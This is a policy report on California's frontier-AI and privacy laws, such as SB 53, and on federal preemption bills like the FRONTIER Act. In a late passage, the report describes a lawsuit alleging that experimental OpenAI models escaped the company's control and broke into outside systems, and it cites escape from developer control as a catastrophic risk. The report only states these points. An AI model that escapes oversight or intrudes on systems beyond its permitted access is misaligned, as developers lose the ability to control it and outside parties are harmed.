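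In his veto message, Newsom announced a group of AI experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Wiener expanded SB 53 to match. The legislature then narrowed the bill in response to opposition. The changes included dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

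The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers above the revenue threshold must:

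- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Covered developers of any revenue must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to BillTrack50, the law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million. It sets no maximum level of risk for a model, so each developer largely writes its own safety standard, which the state then enforces.

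Newsom and Wiener defended SB 53 as a way to fill a gap in federal policy. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office cited the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy and offered the law as a model for the nation. Wiener said California had a responsibility to support innovation while "putting in place commonsense guardrails."

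Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, also told legislators that if federal standards "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill," California should align its rules with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. This is the clearest sign that he would accept a federal standard as strong as SB 53. But he was describing a step California would choose to take, not inviting Congress to preempt the law, and he asked the legislature to keep SB 53's "high bar."

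SB 53 already contains a small version of this arrangement. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates state law. The option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks.

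Anthropic and OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, reacted fairly well to it, but both still wanted a national standard. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, though its head of policy, Jack Clark, told reporters that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations," according to The Hill. An OpenAI spokesperson called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The companies' support makes it harder to argue that SB 53 itself damages American competitiveness, but they gave it after the legislature had removed the provisions that opponents liked least.

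### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

In November 2025, House leaders proposed reviving the moratorium in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders on November 21, before the proposal's text was public. He cited SB 53 and California's efforts to protect children from dangerous chatbots, and wrote that any federal AI law "should serve as a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). This condition is stricter than Newsom's, whose message would have California align with a federal law identical to SB 53. Bonta would still want the state to be free to go further.

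Four days later, Bonta and 35 other attorneys general of states and territories signed a second letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The signers included Republicans from Utah and Tennessee, neither of which joined California's letter against the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill, the following year. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill.

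President Trump was meanwhile preparing an executive order against state AI laws. In *CalPrivacy Opposes New Federal Efforts to Block State Protections*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's staff opposed both the order and the defense bill proposal. Kemp said, "We cannot afford to press pause on privacy." The agency had by then finalized its ADMT rules, so it was defending an existing regulation as well as its power to write one.

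Trump signed the order on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order worked indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some remaining broadband money from states that have them. The funding restriction was similar to the one Kemp and Bonta had opposed in June, except that it came from the president rather than Congress.

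State senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, called Trump's attacks on state AI rules "unacceptable" in *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). He pointed out that both parties had already rejected such federal limits. Their opposition weakened Trump's political case, but a court would consider whether a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

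### California's own measures in 2026

In June 2026 two House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt certain state AI laws for three years. Bonta's condition from the previous November rules out even a temporary federal ceiling. Newsom's position in his signing message is more open to compromise, because it depends on how the federal protections compare with those in SB 53.

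California kept adding laws that federal limits might displace. On September 10, Newsom signed several bills on children's online safety, including one that requires independent safety audits of companion chatbots that children use. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

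On September 30, Newsom signed another group of AI bills. The most exposed to federal preemption is SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or fire someone. The 2025 moratorium would almost certainly have blocked a law like this. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards," according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Businesses had made similar complaints about the ADMT rules, but this time Newsom sided with labor unions.

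He used the occasion to mock Trump. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes him as saying that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House" and announces an executive order declaring that California will keep calling artificial intelligence "artificial intelligence." At about the same time, according to WilmerHale, executives of the top AI companies were meeting Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation.

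Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system for independent evaluation of AI. It restores a much milder form of the outside checks that the legislature had cut from SB 53. Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so." WilmerHale counts California as the third state to adopt independent verification for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia, although McNerney's office called the law the first of its kind in the nation. Being third helps California's case more than being first would, since it suggests that states are copying one another's AI laws as they did with privacy laws.

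In November Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 45 attorneys general backed a federal technology bill, the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) emphasizes that the bill would let states continue their own work to protect children.

Early in December, Bonta and Becker announced a bill to set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" for AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can use on AI systems that build more capable successors, and would make developers wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review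 both limits every quarter. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide computing power between safety work and new capabilities.

Bonta connected the bill to events of that summer. According to Focal News, his office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure its tests and that experimental models had escaped its control and broken into outside systems. The alleged break-ins are far stronger evidence of present harm than the Whole Foods example of 2025. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass similar legislation.

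SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own safety plans, while the new bill would limit what they may do. If it becomes law, a federal standard that only matched SB 53 would fall short of California law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign the bill.

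## California's members of Congress on privacy and AI preemption, 2022 to 2026

Most of California's Democrats in Congress have sided with the state when a federal bill threatened its privacy law, but they are more divided over AI. Several of them opposed the legislature's first bill on the most powerful models, and one now sponsors a federal bill that would displace SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads that effort.

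### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

When the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the ADPPA in July 2022, Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to let states pass stronger privacy laws. The committee rejected it 48 to 8. Every Californian on the committee supported the amendment, including Jerry McNerney, who later moved to the state senate and wrote SB 813, the 2026 law on voluntary evaluation of AI.

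Eshoo and Nanette Barragán of Los Angeles then cast the only two votes against the bill itself. The other Californians on the committee were willing to send it to the House floor with preemption intact, though that did not commit them to support it there. Eshoo's alternative was the Online Privacy Act, which she and Zoe Lofgren of San Jose had introduced. It would have created a federal privacy agency and let states pass stronger protections.

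As Speaker, Nancy Pelosi decided whether the ADPPA would get a floor vote. On September 1 she praised the committee's work but said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, citing the objections of Newsom and the state privacy agency. She never said she would block the bill, and promised to keep working on it with the committee's chair, Frank Pallone, but it never got a floor vote. The bill also faced opposition from Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and thought its enforcement was too weak.

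A House subcommittee approved the APRA by voice vote in May 2024, and Republican leaders canceled the full committee's vote a month later, so no California member had to cast a recorded vote on it. Eshoo left Congress in January 2025. The next month, Obernolte joined a Republican working group on privacy led by John Joyce, who later introduced the SECURE Data Act.

### The delegation and SB 1047

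In August 2024, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Eshoo, Barragán, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first bill on powerful AI models. They argued that methods for testing such models were immature and that the bill could harm open-source developers. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed."

Barragán and Eshoo, who had cast the two votes against the ADPPA, defended California's right to regulate but still objected to how the state used it. In their letter, they objected to one bill and did not ask Congress to preempt anything. Still, the letter showed that the delegation would not defend state AI laws as readily as it had defended the CCPA.

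### The votes on the AI moratorium

The House passed the budget bill containing the ten-year AI moratorium by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. All nine California Republicans voted for it and all 43 California Democrats voted against it. These votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, since the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid and nearly everyone voted with their party. Khanna objected to the moratorium specifically, saying it would stop every state from having basic protections for workers and consumers.

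In a separate vote on the moratorium, the Senate decided 99 to 1 to remove it. California's senators, Democrats Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff, both voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The opposition was weaker than that tally suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted for removal after a compromise collapsed and he could no longer win.

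### The "Californication" hearing

On September 18, 2025, Darrell Issa, a Republican from the San Diego area, chaired a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The title implied that without a federal law, California would set AI rules for the whole country.

Tom Kemp sent the subcommittee a letter the day before. In it, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) repeated its June arguments against preemption and against conditions on federal money. Kemp added that states often hear complaints first and can respond quickly.

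Kemp's best example was data breaches. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people of a breach, and every other state has since passed a similar one. This shows that a state can start a national reform without Congress. It also partly supports Issa, since California set the pattern for the country, although other states chose to follow it. But the last states did not act until 2018, and a company that suffers a national breach still has to check more than 50 state and territorial laws.

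The letter was only about privacy and did not mention SB 53, which the legislature had passed days earlier. That was reasonable for a privacy regulator, but it left the agency without a position on whether states or Congress should regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, the question that would dominate 2026.

### The White House links preemption to children's safety

In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single federal AI rulebook (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). States could keep general laws, such as those against fraud and child sexual abuse material, but Congress would override their other laws on the development and use of AI, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. The framework proposed few new restrictions in return, mainly concerning children,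 including parental controls and age checks.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the fight to remove the moratorium, drafted a bill that offered more in return for preemption. It would combine the Kids Online Safety Act with preemption of some state AI laws.

The White House's framework was a poor offer for California. The state already had laws protecting children from chatbots, and it would have given up its rules on automated decisions and frontier models, for which the White House proposed no equivalent. State lawmakers in California, New York and Colorado had the most to lose, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports criticism from legislators in states with leading AI laws. The bill that Obernolte introduced that summer, with Peters as a sponsor, avoided the trade by leaving state laws on children in place.

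### Obernolte's case for a national standard

Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, served in the California Assembly before he entered Congress. In 2024 he and Ted Lieu, a Los Angeles Democrat, chaired a House task force on AI. According to Center Forward (2026), its report favored rules for particular uses of AI, such as in medicine, over one law for every industry. The report called preemption a tool Congress could use but recommended a study of existing rules first.

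On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act along with an op-ed. They argued that the country needed more uniform rules and that only a bipartisan law would last, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte argues that one clear set of rules would protect people from catastrophic risks while letting American developers keep their lead.

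The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for laws like SB 53 than for privacy laws. More than twenty states have general privacy laws, but Trahan's office names only California, New York and Illinois as having laws like SB 53. A better reason for a federal law is that the same model is available in every state, and a federal agency would be better placed than a state emergency office to judge whether it could help someone build a weapon. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that similarly says these protections "can be better implemented at the federal level."

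### What the Great American AI Act would do

The draft would put duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, they would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as under SB 53. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether the framework was adequate and whether they followed it, which SB 53 does not require. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

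In return, for three years states could not create or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", a clause quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years and also covered the use of AI. The draft expressly preserves state laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws of general applicability and the right to sue under common law.

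Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California could argue that parts of SB 53 survive, such as a company's duty to publish a risk summary when it releases a model, because releasing a model is deployment, although the sponsors clearly did not intend them to.

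Although the draft would replace SB 53 with a federal law that is stricter in several ways, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would also preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The office's reason for preempting it was that it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would write voluntary standards to replace this binding rule.

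### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It preempts fewer kinds of law than the draft, but the preemption never expires. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53.

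The likely effects on California's rules are:

| California rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and incident reports | Suspended for three years | Displaced permanently |
| AB 2013 (training data summaries) | Suspended for three years | Kept |
| SB 942 (watermarks) | Partly suspended for three years | Kept |
| ADMT rules | Kept | Kept |
| SB 947 (automated firing and discipline) | Kept | Kept |
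| Proposed limits on computing power | Barred for three years | Unclear |

The ADMT rules are well placed to survive preemption under both texts because they govern how a business uses software to make decisions about people. The FRONTIER Act names privacy law among the tools states may use to regulate deployment. The agency also requires a business to assess the risks before it uses personal data to train such software. Under the June draft, a developer could have challenged that requirement as a regulation of development. The FRONTIER Act makes that challenge much harder because the assessment concerns privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

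SB 53 is more vulnerable to preemption, though California could argue that a law that took effect in January 2026 does not impose "new" obligations. But the federal bill also stops states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones, and a court might consult the sponsors' summary. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

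The June draft would have blocked the cap in the computing power bill that Bonta and Becker announced in December, because the cap plainly regulates development. The revised version, the FRONTIER Act, may not block the cap, because it is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. The Act would probably still block the monthly reports and outside checks that go with the cap.

Federal coverage would also differ from California's. A developer would have to publish a framework if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. This would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which SB 53's strictest duties do not. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would be exempt from the federal duty, and California could no longer impose its own. The Commerce Department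 could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

Developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but the ban on state rules would take effect immediately. California and the federal government might both be unable to require a framework for much of that year. Congress could easily fix this by starting preemption when the federal duties begin.

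The bill's biggest advantage over state law is that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power SB 53 does not give California. The first order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with a renewable 90-day order after making a written finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive safety reports and enforce the bill's ordinary duties, a larger role than the SECURE Data Act would give them.

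### Support for the bill and its prospects

Scott Peters of San Diego is the only California Democrat among the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Peters says he backed the June draft so that Congress could develop a better bill, and he praises the result for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." In 2022 he supported Eshoo's attempt to let states exceed the federal privacy law. The two positions are compatible if he thinks frontier models need national rules and personal data does not, but he has clearly moved closer to supporting federal standards that states cannot exceed.

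Other California Democrats were more critical of the June draft. Lieu and Lofgren help lead the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which judged the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). That judgment does not rule out support for a stronger federal law that preempts some state rules.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a ceiling. The revision only partly satisfied his group, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows. The White House may be harder to satisfy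 because it has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has not advanced since its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The November 2026 election

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. This makes another moratorium like the one in the 2025 budget bill unlikely, since Republicans relied on their majorities to advance it. A narrower bill like the FRONTIER Act has better prospects, because three of its six sponsors are Democrats. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the election will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump can still veto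 whatever Congress passes.

San Francisco elected Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House seat that Pelosi is leaving. His opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026). CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Pelosi had endorsed Chan. Wiener wrote the California law that the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace.
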